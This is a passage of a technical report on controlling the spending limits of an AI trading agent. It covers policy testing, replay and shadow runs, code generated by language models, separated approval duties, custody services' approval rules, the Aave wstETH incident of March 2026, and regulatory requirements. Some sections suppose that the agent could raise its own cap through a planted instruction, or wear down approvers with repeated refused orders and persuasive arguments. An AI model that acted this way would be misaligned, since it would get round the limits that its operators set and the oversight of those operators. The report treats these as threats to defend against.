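### Tests at each boundary

The easiest test is to submit orders at and just above each old and new limit. Someone should work out the expected verdicts from the requirement, without looking at the code.

| Order | Already spent | Version 12 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $0 | allow | allow |
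| $50,001 | $0 | deny | allow |
| $60,000 | $0 | deny | allow |
| $60,001 | $0 | deny | deny |
| $20,000 | $130,000 | allow | allow |
| $20,001 | $130,000 | allow | deny |
| $60,000 | $90,000 | deny | allow |
| $60,000 | $90,001 | deny | deny |

The last two rows test both caps together. Tests can also submit orders in sequence, so one order just before midnight and another just after would expose the mistake that the solver misses.

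Boundary tests find only the errors somebody thought to look for. The eight cases above would all pass even if the editor had accidentally deleted the list of approved assets. The operator should therefore rerun every test written for version 12 and investigate any result that changes unexpectedly. In *Automated Test Generation for Access Control Policies via Change-Impact Analysis*, Martin and Xie (2007) warn that tests written by hand often miss some of a policy's behaviour and propose generating tests by comparing versions. An operator can do this in a simple form by adding each of the solver's counterexamples to the permanent test set.

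### Replaying past proposals

Replaying old decision records under version 13 shows how often the change would affect real proposals, which neither a solver nor a boundary test can do.

The running total complicates replay because the recorded total depends on what version 12 allowed. Suppose the agent made four proposals one morning, after spending nothing in the previous 24 hours. Version 12 refused the first, so the agent tried again with a smaller order. The table shows the verdicts, with the running total in brackets.

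| Proposal | Version 12 | Version 13 with recorded totals | Version 13 with recalculated totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55,000 | deny | **allow** ($55,000) | **allow** ($55,000) |
| $50,000, second attempt | allow ($50,000) | allow ($50,000) | allow ($105,000) |
| $45,000 | allow ($95,000) | allow ($95,000) | allow ($150,000) |
| $20,000 | allow ($115,000) | allow ($115,000) | **deny** (would be $170,000) |

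With recorded totals, the replay leaves out the $55,000 that the agent would already have spent under version 13. Recalculating the totals fixes this but counts both the first order and its replacement. Under version 13, the agent would have had no reason to place the replacement order. It would have spent $55,000, $45,000 and $20,000, and version 13 would have allowed all three.

A more serious problem arises if the agent knew about the old $50,000 cap, because it may then never have proposed a larger order. The records would contain no orders between $50,000 and $60,000, and replay would show only new refusals. Version 13 would look like a pure tightening, although the agent might start placing $60,000 orders as soon as it learned of the new cap. Replay can therefore prove that a change loosens the policy, but it can't rule out loosening.

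When a new version adds requirements, replaying old runs can overstate how much work it would stop. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a model turn an 88-rule policy for medical-records agents into Cedar, then replayed recorded runs. The new rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent on an ordinary task tried to send data to the records system. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and to get confirmation before changing anything. An agent working under those rules might have done both and then proceeded, so the replay probably overstates their effect.

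An operator can partly correct for the old limits by altering the records. For example, increasing every past order by 20% turns a $50,000 order into a $60,000 one. These orders are artificial, but they test the new policy on order sizes that the agent used to avoid.

### Running both versions at once

In parallel running, often called "shadow mode", the engine evaluates each live proposal under both versions. The enforcement point applies version 12's decision, while the system records version 13's decision without enforcing it.

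A parallel run can reveal problems that replay can't. If version 13 uses a new price source, the old records don't contain that source's prices, but a parallel run collects them. It also shows whether version 13 is too slow, crashes on unusual proposals or often lacks data it needs.

The trial version, version 13, must not affect live trading. If both versions reserved $20,000 for the same order, the daily allowance would run out twice as fast, so version 13 needs its own record of spending. It also must not issue approvals that the enforcement point would accept.

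Parallel running can also miss rare events. An event that happens once a month on average has less than a 40% chance of happening during a two-week trial, and a sudden market crash is much rarer. The agent is still working under version 12 during the trial, so its proposals avoid breaching the old limits, just as they did in the records.

To see how the agent responds to version 13, the operator has to let it trade under that version in a test copy with simulated money. The operator has to run the test several times because the model's output varies. The agent might place larger orders, or it might use up the smaller daily cap by noon and spend the afternoon submitting proposals that the engine refuses. A simulated market won't react to trades exactly as a real one does, so the test is a better guide to the agent's proposals than to its profits.

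### Policy code written by a language model

Some operators may ask a language model to turn a written policy into code. The code usually compiles, which means it follows the grammar of the policy language, but it can still misstate the policy. For example, a rule that caps orders at $500,000 compiles even if the written limit is $50,000.

In *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) tested a system that translates English access rules into Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent. Given 485 statements, it set aside 96 as unclear and wrote code for the other 389, of which 371 (95.3%) compiled. But only 305 of the 371 passed the system's own tests for requests that should be allowed. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy blame most of these failures on bad tests rather than bad code. Bad code could also pass, because the same system wrote both the code and the tests, and if it misread a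 rule, both could contain the same mistake.

The later paper *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) compares a single request to Claude with a longer process. The longer process extracts who may do what, to which resource and under what conditions, then writes the code, tests it and sends errors back to the model. It produced code that passed every check for 50.3% of 372 statements, compared with 15.3% for the single request. Most of the difference arose because the single request often produced no code.

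On the 77 statements for which both methods produced code, every policy from the single request compiled, but only 74.0% passed all the checks. Eight of the statements prohibited something, and the single request produced a working prohibition for only three. In a typical failure, the code refused requests by default but contained no rule against the prohibited action, so a permission elsewhere in the policy could still allow it. Models also dropped conditions, so a rule about "the assigned nurse" could become a rule about any nurse. The same error in a financial policy could change "the customer's own account" to "a customer account".

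A solver can catch more of these errors if it can compare the code with something. In Vatsa, Shome and colleagues' *AutoCedar* (2026), a model breaks the written policy into short statements, each covering one requirement, and a person or another model approves them. Ordinary code combines the approved statements into a floor, which the policy must allow, and a ceiling, which it must not exceed. The model then writes the full policy in code, and a solver checks it against both. If the policy allows too much, the model receives an example of a request the policy should refuse and an instruction to tighten the policy.

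Vatsa and colleagues tested this on 200 written policies, each with a reference version in Cedar. The finished policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 89.0% of cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs didn't finish. Another 19 policies passed every solver check but were still wrong, because the approved statements did not match the requirement. Seventeen of those 19 allowed at least one request that the reference refused. The Lean-Agent Protocol has the same weakness, since its proofs also begin after the translation.

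Other checks look for changes in meaning directly. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that translates each extracted rule back into an English sentence. A model then compares the rule with the original text in a separate call, and any rule it flags goes to a person. Mondl and colleagues also had a second model judge whether the code matched the written policy. These checks can find errors that a compiler can't, but a model that misread the original sentence may misread it again.

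When a model edits an existing policy, comparing the new version with the previous one is a better check. If the operator asks for version 13's two new caps, a solver can confirm that the model's code makes different decisions from version 12 only for the two groups of orders that should be affected. The first version of a policy has nothing earlier to compare it with, so a person has to check each rule against the written requirement and choose the boundary tests without the model's help.

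## Approving policy changes without weakening controls

Version 12's $50,000 order cap protects the portfolio only until someone changes the cap. An attacker or impatient trader who can't get a $60,000 order past the policy engine may find it easier to introduce a policy version that allows it. The operator therefore has to control policy changes as carefully as it controls trades.

### Who proposes, approves and deploys

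Changing a policy requires three powers: proposing a new version, approving it, and deploying it as the version the engine applies. Separation of duties means giving such powers to different people, so that one mistake or one stolen password is not enough to put a bad policy into effect.

Almost anyone can propose a change, because a draft has no effect by itself. Traders often know best when a limit interferes with their work, and the agent can report which rules blocked its orders. But the agent must not be able to approve or deploy changes. If it could, a planted instruction could make it raise a cap and then place an order that the old cap would have blocked.

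People whose pay depends on the agent's trading results should not approve or deploy changes. Suppose a manager receives 10% of the agent's profits and bears none of its losses, and loosening a limit is equally likely to gain or lose $100,000. On average the change makes no profit, but the manager gains $5,000. Even an honest manager in that position may underestimate the risk.

Deployment needs protection too, since anyone who can write directly to the engine's policy store can bypass approval. It is safer to have a program deploy new versions only after it has checked the approvals.

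An operator who works alone can't separate these powers. They can partly make up for this by keeping a second set of limits at a custody service that requires an outside approver, and by delaying any loosening for at least a day.

### Approval rules at custody services

Custody services have to stop a thief from changing a customer's withdrawal rules and then making a withdrawal. They use different methods, and each leaves part of the protection to the operator.

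At the exchange Kraken, members of an organisation's account can never approve their own requests. Kraken's *Policies, approvals, and governance* also describes an optional lock on policies. Changing or unlocking a locked policy requires approval from other members, even for the account's owner. A pending request still needs the number of approvals required when it began, so nobody can push it through by lowering that number. However, an organisation can remove a member even if that leaves too few approvers, and requests can get stuck as a result.

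BitGo, a custody company, locks each policy 48 hours after the customer sets it. According to BitGo's *Creating, Configuring, and Archiving Policies*, the customer must then ask support staff to unlock it for a stated period, after which it locks again. BitGo's *Wallet and Enterprise Policy Unlock Requests* explains that staff check the customer's identity on a recorded video call. In an example in BitGo's *Policies FAQs*, one user submits a change for approval that raises a spending limit from $50,000 to $100,000, and a second user can't edit the policy while that change is pending. According to BitGo's *Update Policy Rules*, administrators can't approve their own changes if the customer has set an approval requirement, but without one this restriction doesn't apply.

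BitGo's lock applies to cuts as well as rises, so a customer who urgently wants a lower limit may have to wait for support.

Anchorage Digital, another custodian, requires a set number of administrators to approve a change with a fingerprint or face scan, after which the company reviews the change. Anchorage Digital's *Administrator policy* also describes "sub-quorums", which require some of the approvals to come from a named group. An operator could use one to require approval from the risk team, so that three traders can't approve a higher cap on their own.

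Fireblocks sends each policy change to an approval group. Fireblocks' *Create edit and publish a Policy* says approvers can compare the old and new rules, with the altered values shaded. The new policy becomes active as soon as they approve it, so an operator who wants a delay has to arrange one separately. The approval group can include a program, but it should never include the agent's own account. Fireblocks' *Update the draft with a new set of rules by policy types* warns of "significant security risks" when software edits policies, and recommends that people edit and approve them by hand.

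### Signed releases

An operator that runs its own policy engine can build a similar process from digital signatures. Each approval should apply to one exact policy, not to a description such as "raise the order cap a little":

1. A program calculates the hash of the complete draft and compares the draft with the version in force.
2. Each approver reads the comparison and signs a short statement with a private key on their own device. The statement contains the new version's number, hash and start time, and the hash of the version it replaces.
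3. The deployment program checks that the draft still matches the signed hash, that enough different approvers have signed, and that the proposer isn't one of them.
4. At the start time, the program checks that the version named in the statement is still in force, and then releases the new one to every engine.

The last check matters when two changes overlap. Suppose that on Monday the approvers sign a draft due to take effect on Thursday. On Tuesday the operator removes a hacked token from the approved list. The draft still contains Monday's list, so releasing it would put the token back. The program blocks the release because the version in force has changed, and the proposer has to redo the draft with the new list.

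Signatures don't help if approvers see something different from what they are signing. In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit after a tampered web page showed its signers a harmless transaction in place of the real one. Each approver's own device should therefore calculate the hash and the comparison, without relying on the proposer's screen.

The operator must also choose how many signatures to require. If a change needs two of three, a thief with one key can't approve it, and the group can still act if one signer is absent. The lending service Aave requires both signers in a two-member group to approve routine risk changes, according to LlamaRisk, which advises Aave on risk. If either signer loses its key, the group can't act. *[ARFC] Aave Governance Emergency Guardian* describes a separate emergency group that needs five of nine signatures, so it can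 still act with four members absent.

### Tightening at once, loosening after a delay

If every change needs two signatures and a three-day wait, the operator can't react when something goes wrong. If no change does, a thief can raise the caps in minutes. An asymmetric procedure handles the two directions differently:

| Result of comparing the versions | Approval | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Only refuses more, and leaves sales and withdrawals alone | one authorised person | at once |
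| Allows anything new | two people, neither of them the proposer | after a delay |
| Restricts a sale or withdrawal | two people | after a delay, except in an emergency |
| The solver can't tell | two people | after a delay |

The draft from the previous section, which raises the order cap to $60,000 and cuts the daily cap to $150,000, would have to wait because it allows some orders that the current policy blocks. The operator can split it so that the lower daily cap takes effect today as version 13 and the higher order cap waits as version 14. The approvers then also see the increase on its own, so the cut can't make it look harmless.

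A delay gives people time to notice a bad change and cancel it, so it should be longer than the longest period when nobody is checking. A 24-hour delay that starts on Friday evening is too short if the approvers return on Monday. The drawback is that an outdated policy stays in force during the delay, as it did in Guda and colleagues' credit deployment.

Silence during the delay should not count as approval. *[ARFC] Manual Risk Agents (manual AGRS migration)*, a proposal for Aave, would have one firm submit a change and another check it during a one-day wait. If the second firm did nothing, the change would take effect automatically. This prevents hold-ups when the checker is busy, but a bad change is also most likely to get through then.

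### Morpho's vaults

Morpho, a lending system on public blockchains, builds much of the asymmetric procedure into its software. Depositors put tokens into a vault, which lends them out in several markets. The current version, Vaults V2, divides control among four roles, described in Morpho's *Roles & Capabilities*. The owner appoints the curator and the sentinels. The curator appoints the allocators and sets the caps on each market and type of collateral. An allocator, often a bot, moves money within those caps, much as the example agent trades within its policy. A sentinel can only reduce risk.

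| Change | Who can make it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Move money within the caps | allocator | none |
| Cut a cap | curator or sentinel | none |
| Cancel a pending change | curator or sentinel | none |
| Raise a cap or connect a new place to lend | curator | set for each kind of change |
| Shorten a delay | curator | as long as the delay being shortened |
| Replace the curator or a sentinel | owner | none |

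Under Morpho's rule, if cap increases must wait seven days, shortening that delay also takes seven days. Otherwise, a thief with the curator's key could cut the delay to zero and immediately raise every cap. An operator should protect its own approval rules in the same way, because reducing the number of required signatures from two to one loosens the controls even though it changes no cap.

Morpho's *Timelock* gives example delays of seven days for connecting an untested lending contract and one day for appointing an allocator. But every delay in a new V2 vault is zero until the curator changes it, so a vault can have timelocks that impose no wait. Morpho's guidance for curators requires a delay of at least 72 hours for a vault to be listed on Morpho's website.

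A curator can also give up a power permanently by making its delay infinite. This is useful only if nothing else can produce the same effect. Morpho points out that a vault can fix which outside contract determines who may withdraw, but anyone who can still edit that contract controls withdrawals. Similarly, a permanent rule that the agent may buy only approved assets offers little protection if anyone can edit the list.

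The owner is the weak point because a thief with the owner's key can immediately appoint a new curator and remove the sentinels. The new curator still has to wait before any loosening of the policy takes effect, but there may be nobody left to cancel it, so depositors have to withdraw before the delay ends. A firm trading its own money has no depositors to raise the alarm, so it should send notice of every pending change to someone outside the group that can approve it.

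### Tightenings that block an exit

Morpho doesn't treat every restriction as safe. Its vaults can have "gates" that limit who may deposit or withdraw money, or transfer shares of the vault. Three of the four kinds can trap people's money, and the fourth only stops new deposits. Changes to all four go through the delay system. If depositors learn a week ahead that a gate will close, they can withdraw their money first.

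The example agent could run into the same problem with its approved list. Suppose the operator removes a token after reports of fraud. If the list covers both purchases and sales, the agent can no longer sell the tokens it already holds, even as the price falls. The policy should have separate lists for buying and selling, and a token should leave the selling list only when the portfolio holds none of it or the law forbids the sale.

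Price rules can also trap money. Cutting the slippage tolerance on sales from 2% to 0.5% counts as a tightening because it blocks more trades, but in a fast market it could block every sale. The solver from the previous section can look for such cases by checking whether the new version allows every sale the old one did.

A complete freeze is sometimes right, for example if a thief is selling the portfolio to an accomplice. The freeze should end automatically after a few hours unless two people renew it, and the operator should have another way to sell in the meantime. Morpho's *Exit an illiquid vault in kind* explains a fallback for depositors. If the vault has lent out the money they want back, they can take over part of its lending position instead.

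### Temporary increases

Suppose the operator wants an $80,000 order cap for two days while the agent rearranges the portfolio. The end date belongs in the policy itself:

```
order_cap = 80000 if decision_time < temporary_end else 50000
```

The engine then returns to the $50,000 cap automatically. Replay still works because the decision record includes the decision time. The policy version doesn't change when the increase ends, so the enforcement point can't use the version number to reject an old approval for an $80,000 order. Each approval issued under the higher cap should therefore expire no later than the increase does.

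By contrast, BitGo's time-limited unlock restricts only when the customer can edit a policy, and a higher limit stays in force after the policy locks again. A limit meant to be temporary can last for years if it has no end date, as Citigroup's widened price control did.

Extending a temporary increase loosens the policy again, so it should require new signatures. After a second extension, the operator should either make the higher limit permanent, with a full review, or let the increase expire.

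### Emergency changes

In an emergency, one person should be able to cut any purchase cap to zero. Morpho's sentinel can do this, and can also cancel pending changes and pull money back from a market. According to Morpho's *Act as a Sentinel in the Curator App*, a sentinel can't raise caps, lend money or change roles. A thief with a sentinel's key could stop the vault from lending but couldn't steal from it, so it is reasonable to give the key to several people, or even to a monitoring program.

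Cutting caps can stop a compromised bot sooner than removing it. Morpho's *Emergency Procedures (Vaults V2)* notes that removing an allocator may take effect only after a delay, while setting the caps to zero immediately stops it from lending more. The operator of a trading agent can likewise set the agent's caps to zero and investigate afterwards.

The order of emergency steps can matter. Suppose a vault lends to a market that keeps accruing interest its borrowers will never pay. The vault's share price rises, and depositors who leave early are overpaid at the expense of those who stay. Morpho's procedure first cuts the caps, then stops the share price from rising, and then withdraws money from the market. Withdrawing the money first would give depositors who leave early more cash to take. An operator should write down and rehearse such steps, because people under pressure may not work out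 the right order.

New rules may also not apply to transactions already under way. Fireblocks generally applies the policy that was active when a customer submitted a transaction, so after an emergency restriction somebody must cancel pending transactions separately.

Delaying every change can slow emergency responses. The proposal for Aave's manual changes adds a one-day wait, which would also delay an existing emergency measure, cutting a token's caps to 1. The proposed solution is a separate contract that lets Aave's guardians make those cuts immediately.

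Some urgent changes loosen controls. When LlamaRisk took over routine risk changes at Aave in April 2026, it first raised a supply cap, an increase it described as urgently needed. A trading agent might suddenly need a higher limit to repay a loan before the lender sells the collateral. The operator can prepare by reviewing an emergency version of the policy in advance, such as one that allows larger repayments but not larger purchases. Two people could then activate it immediately, and it would expire within a day.

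### Rollback

Returning to an older policy version can loosen controls, even if that version worked before, because it restores any permission the newer version removed. The operator should compare the older version with the one in force, just as for any other draft, and treat the rollback as a loosening if it allows anything more. Fireblocks lets a customer reload the previous policy only as a draft, which the approval group must approve again, and Anchorage requires the usual approvals to reset a policy to its default.

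Approval can be too slow when a new version blocks every action by mistake. The approvers can avoid this delay by signing a rollback with each release. For version 13, they would sign version 12's rules under a new number, valid for a few days and only while version 13 is in force. If an emergency change has replaced version 13, the signed rollback no longer works, so it can't undo that change.

When a new policy version seems to allow too much, the engine can apply both the old and new versions and allow a proposal only if both do. One person can switch this on because the combination can't be looser than either version. The combination must still let the agent sell.

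### Small steps and a fixed baseline

A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before can approve a large increase without noticing. Five rises of 10% take the order cap from $50,000 to about $80,500:

| Rise | New cap | Above the previous cap | Above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $55,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | $60,500 | 10% | 21% |
| Third | $66,550 | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | $73,205 | 10% | 46% |
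| Fifth | $80,526 | 10% | 61% |

The operator should therefore also compare each change with a baseline that only a full review can change, such as the last version that went through one. If the operator allows ordinary approvals up to 25% above the baseline, the limit is $62,500 and the third rise needs a full review.

Limits on the speed of change don't prevent this. The proposal for Aave's manual changes keeps an existing rule that lets a supply or borrowing cap double every three days. Ten doublings in a month would multiply a cap by 1,024, and even a 3% increase every three days would multiply it by roughly 36 in a year.

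Increases in different limits also compound one another. An attacker could make the example agent overpay by $3,000 a day, an amount that depends on both the daily cap and the price margin. If both rise by 10% five times, it reaches about $7,600. The baseline comparison should include this worst-case loss as well as each limit.

An emergency cut to a limit should not change the baseline from which later increases are measured. In March 2026, Aave cut its borrowing cap for one token from 180,000 to 1. If increases were measured from the reduced cap and limited to one doubling every three days, restoring the original cap would have taken more than seven weeks. Measured from the old baseline, restoring it is not an increase, though somebody should still confirm that the emergency is over.

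### The Aave incident of 10 March 2026

The token in that emergency was wstETH, which represents ether that earns rewards, so its exchange rate against ordinary ether slowly rises. Aave's borrowers use it as collateral. If someone could push the reported rate up, they could borrow more than their collateral was worth, so Aave limits the rate:

highest rate = snapshot rate + growth per second × (current time − snapshot time)

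The snapshot rate is a past rate, and the snapshot time is supposed to be when that rate applied. If the market rate exceeds the highest allowed rate, Aave uses the highest allowed rate.

Chaos Labs, then Aave's main risk adviser, ran a program that updated these numbers automatically. Aave calls such programs risk agents, though this one follows an algorithm and does not trade. The *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* authorised it to raise the snapshot rate by at most 3% and change the growth rate by at most 10% every three days. The proposal listed no limit for the snapshot time.

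Because the snapshot was more than a year old, the program would have raised the rate by 6.1%, from 1.1572 to 1.2282, but the 3% bound limited the new rate to 1.1919. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* explains that the snapshot time still moved all the way to its target, which was seven days before the update.

| | Before | Intended | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot rate | 1.1572 | 1.2282 | 1.1919 |
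| Age of snapshot time | over a year | 7 days | 7 days |
| Highest rate | above the market rate | about 1.230 | 1.1939 |

The market rate was about 1.229. The higher snapshot rate added about 0.035 to the limit, but the newer snapshot time removed at least 0.07 of accumulated growth. The limit fell below the market rate, and Aave priced wstETH about 2.85% too low.

Many borrowers had used wstETH to borrow nearly as much ether as Aave permitted, so this small drop pushed them over the limit. Aave then lets anyone repay a borrower's debt and take the collateral at a discount. LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) counts 47 such liquidations in about two minutes, which repaid $26.6 million of debt. The update was the program's first, about two hours after Aave had authorised it.

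The borrowers lost far less than $26 million, because the liquidations also cancelled their debts. LlamaRisk puts the damage at $1.03 million, of which about $761,000 came from the low price and $267,000 from the discount. Chaos Labs' figure of 499 ether was worth almost exactly the same at that day's price. Aave recovered about 154 ether, and Chaos Labs said Aave's treasury would have to cover no more than 345.

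Chaos Labs paused all updates after about an hour and a half, but the wrong price remained for just over four hours, until the two firms that then controlled manual changes corrected the numbers. The liquidations had finished long before then. A person watching an automated change can't react within two minutes, so the check has to come before the change.

### Two explanations of the error

Chaos Labs first described the incident as a configuration problem, not a design flaw in the price limit or its own program. In a later reply, it accepted responsibility for the update and called the problem an edge case that normal, regular updates could not produce. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* attributes the error to the program, because the contract's 3% bound was known and fixed. It argues that running the update on a copy of the blockchain, or simply checking that the new limit exceeded the market rate,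 would have revealed the error.

LlamaRisk had an interest in this conclusion because it was asking for the power to co-sign such changes, but its explanation fits the facts better. Aave introduced the program because these numbers could go without updates for long periods, so its designers should have expected an old snapshot on the first day. The contract's design was also partly at fault, because it limited one of two linked numbers and accepted the other without a matching check.

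The update also shows how the rule "tighten at once" can fail. A lower limit on the price of collateral forced existing borrowers out of their positions, even though it looked like a tightening because it let people borrow less. A process that automatically approved every lower limit would have approved this one.

### Changing linked numbers together

Linked numbers should change together or not at all. If the 3% bound blocks part of an update, the contract should reject the whole update and keep the old pair. The old pair still worked on 10 March, and a person could then have decided what to do.

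Another solution, which Chaos Labs planned to use, is to choose a snapshot time that gives nearly the intended limit with the lower snapshot rate. On 10 March, that time would have been between four and five months earlier, because a lower starting rate needs more time to grow. Chaos Labs also planned to reject any update that would put the limit below the current rate plus an allowance for growth. This check is more general because it tests the resulting limit and would catch other combinations of bad inputs.

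Some values in version 12 must also change together. If the engine starts counting money in cents instead of dollars, its order cap must change from 50,000 to 5,000,000. If the cap changes first, the agent can spend $5,000,000 on one order, and if the unit changes first, the cap falls to $500. A new price feed may need a different maximum price age and a wider margin. Releasing the whole policy as one version avoids partial changes, as long as no later program trims individual values.

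### What Aave changed afterwards

Chaos Labs left Aave soon after the incident, and its automated updates stopped on 8 April. Its departure plan replaced them with manual changes, which LlamaRisk and Aave Labs must now sign together. LlamaRisk recommends each change, and Aave Labs checks its technical details and security. This adds a human check to updates like the one on 10 March, but it is slower, and the old snapshots that led to the error can build up again if people forget to update them.

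Aave may automate these price limits again. In May 2026, its token holders voted to renew LlamaRisk's contract, and LlamaRisk's proposal includes a new automated system for them. Aave would be able to check a cryptographic identifier to confirm which program produced an update. This would help address LlamaRisk's complaint that nobody outside Chaos Labs could inspect the old program. But a valid identifier doesn't mean the program is correct, since the faulty update would have carried one too.

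LlamaRisk also asked for a review before Aave gives any program the power to change a parameter. The reviewers would work out what happens if the program makes the most extreme change its bounds permit. An operator that lets software adjust its agent's limits should do the same and test combinations of extreme values, because the danger at Aave came from two values that each looked acceptable alone.

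### Signs of decay

Controls can weaken even when every change follows the procedure. The decision records and approval records show some early signs:

| Sign | What to measure | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions become more common | share of orders that go through only because a person allowed them | the agent has new tasks |
| Overrides become permanent | temporary increases with two or more extensions | the old limit no longer fits |
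| Limits rise after refusals | increases within a week of a refusal under the same rule | the limit was too low from the start |
| Approvers stop reading | time between opening a change and signing it | the change was trivial |
| Routine changes use the emergency route | emergency changes with no matching incident | the normal route is too slow |

A yearly review, which some regulators require, would find these patterns late. A monthly count takes a few minutes once a program collects the figures.

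Cap increases that follow refused orders deserve the most suspicion, because the agent can cause them. An attacker could make it submit one $55,000 order after another, each with a plausible explanation, until a tired operator raises the cap. In at least one case in the *ReguSim* experiment, model judges accepted more invalid orders when they saw the trader's reasons, and people may be persuaded in the same way. The approvers should therefore see the number and size of the refused orders but not the model's arguments for them. Somebody should also estimate how much money the firm lost because of the refusals. If the loss is close to zero, the cap can stay where it is.

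The operator can test the approvers as well as the policy. Once or twice a year, someone could submit a draft that raises the order cap to $500,000 with the description "fix typing error", and set the deployment program to reject it even if it is approved. If two people sign the draft, the approval process needs repair before the next real change.

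## What financial regulators require of limits and changes to them

An operator trading its own money can decide whether to test its approvers or give every limit an owner, but a regulated firm has less choice. US law requires a broker to set trading limits in advance, keep control of them and review them every year. EU and UK law put similar duties on investment firms that trade by algorithm.

These laws are older than language-model agents and apply whether a person, a simple program or a model chose the trade. Regulators have recently published advice about AI agents, but most of it explains how existing rules apply.

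### Limits set in advance

The main US rule is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. It applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system, or that let customers do so. It generally covers any security traded there, including shares, options and bonds, according to *Market Access Rule* by FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers.

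The broker's system must reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also reject orders whose price or size suggests a mistake, and orders that look like accidental repeats. An SEC staff summary adds that it must block orders for securities the broker or customer is restricted from trading, which this report calls an eligibility rule.

The EU equivalent is Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a binding standard for investment firms that use algorithms to trade financial instruments such as shares and derivatives. A program counts as an algorithm if it decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement. An agent that chooses its own trades would normally count.

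The UK kept a copy of this standard when it left the EU, and the FCA was still using it when it published its review of trading firms' controls in August 2025. The UK is gradually moving inherited EU rules into its regulators' own rulebooks, so a firm should work from the FCA's current text.

The table compares the required controls with version 12.

| Control | US broker | EU standard | Version 12 |
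|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one order | size limit | maximum value | $50,000 |
| Quantity in one order | size limit | maximum volume | none |
| Price | price limit | price collar | 1.5% above the reference price |
| Total exposure | credit or capital threshold | market and credit risk limits | $200,000 a day, 20% in one asset |
| Repeated orders | block likely duplicates | stop a strategy after a set number of repeats | none |
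| Number of messages | not named in the rule | maximum number | none |

Version 12 would therefore not be enough for an EU investment firm. The missing limit on repeats is the most important one for an agent. Under the EU standard, a strategy that has repeated a set number of times must switch off until a designated person turns it back on. That would stop a malfunctioning agent from placing the same small order all afternoon, even if the orders' total stayed below the daily cap.

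Both laws leave the firm to choose the numerical limits, and the firm has to be able to justify them. FINRA criticises firms that set thresholds unreasonable for their business or can't produce documents showing why a threshold is reasonable. It also expects price and size limits to reflect how much of a security is available to trade and how long the supply takes to recover after a large order.

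The policy code alone shows only that the $50,000 cap exists, so the best evidence for the cap would be a short file stored with the policy version. The file would contain the sizes of past orders, the reason for choosing $50,000, and the results of tests with orders of $50,000, $50,001, and an amount with an extra zero.

FINRA also describes practices it considers effective but does not require. One is to have a substitute ready when a price is missing, such as the last sale price when the current best quote is unavailable. A policy can allow this and still refuse purchases when data are missing, as long as it names the substitute and its maximum age in advance. Another practice is to compare each part of a split order with the price at the start of the order instead of the latest price.

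### Control over the limits

Rule 15c3-5 requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with only limited exceptions (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, Federal Register, 2010). For example, a broker can assign some regulatory checks by written contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better, but it can't assign the financial limits.

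When a customer connects the example agent to a broker, the broker has to run its own check, even if the customer runs a policy engine and offers to show the broker every decision record. This is because the customer can change version 12 whenever it likes. The broker may use software from a supplier that is independent of the customer, but only the broker may have the power to set the limits.

FINRA found that some brokers had let a trading system choose their thresholds. An older FINRA page, *Market Access Controls*, reports that some firms were unsure what their thresholds were and could not monitor how much of each they had used. In the EU, too, a firm remains fully responsible for trading software it buys or outsources and must know enough about it to comply with the standard.

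A firm can show that it controls changes to its policy with signed releases and a list of every person and program able to make changes. Records of failed attempts to change the policy are stronger evidence. To produce them, the firm can have the agent's, the supplier's and a trader's accounts each try to raise the order cap in a test copy, and log the refusals. It should repeat the test after any change to access rights.

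### Review of changes

FINRA has found problems much like the $80,000 cap that nobody remembers to lower. Some brokers changed credit or capital thresholds during the day without requiring approval or recording a reason. Others had no procedure to ensure that a temporary threshold returned to its earlier value. FINRA lists these as failures under a binding rule.

An end date in the policy deals with the second failure, but the firm should also test that the increase ends on time. FINRA recommends reviewing any automated control that reverses a temporary increase. For the example agent, a tester could submit a $50,001 order one second after the increase ends and save the record of the refusal.

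The EU standard is more detailed about changes to software. A person chosen by senior management must authorise a new trading algorithm, or a substantial update to one, before the firm uses it. Someone with the same authority must review any material change to the live trading environment, and must examine larger changes more closely. The firm must also tell its compliance staff, its risk staff and the traders responsible for the algorithm about changes to how its systems work.

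The standard does not give a formula for "material". A solver can help by comparing two policy versions to find any loosened risk limit, which is a sensible candidate for review. But tightening a limit can matter just as much. On Aave, for example, a lower price limit forced borrowers out of their positions.

A change to the language model probably needs the same review, even if the policy stays at version 12. The model determines which orders are proposed, so it is part of the trading algorithm. A new model might trade five times as often or trade different assets without exceeding the caps. A firm should keep the model at a fixed version where the provider allows it, test a replacement with simulated money, and record who authorised the switch.

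Limits also need review when nobody has changed them. Rule 15c3-5 requires a review of the controls' effectiveness at least once a year. The EU standard requires a yearly self-assessment, with a validation report that risk staff write, internal auditors examine and senior management approves. FINRA found firms that could not document their reviews, in some cases because they had no inventory of the systems and thresholds they had reviewed. A firm with versioned policies can generate that inventory automatically, but a person still has to judge whether each threshold is appropriate.

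The EU standard lets a firm send an order that a hard limit has blocked only in exceptional circumstances, and the override must be temporary and apply to a specific trade. The risk staff must verify the override and a designated individual must authorise it. In the example system, the override would be a signed exception that covers one proposal ID and expires within minutes. Raising the cap for every order would go further than the standard allows.

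### Records

A US broker must keep a written description of its market access controls. Under the SEC's record-keeping rules, it must keep that description until three years after it stops using the controls. If version 13 of the controls replaced version 12 today, the broker would have to keep the description of version 12 for another three years. The rule requires a description, so it does not clearly require the broker to keep a working copy of the old policy engine.

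The EU standard lists what a firm must be able to find out about each material change to its trading software. A signed policy release already contains most of this information.

| What the firm must be able to determine | Where a signed release records it |
|---|---|
| When the change happened | start time and deployment log |
| Who made it | identity of the proposer |
| Who approved it | approvers' signatures |
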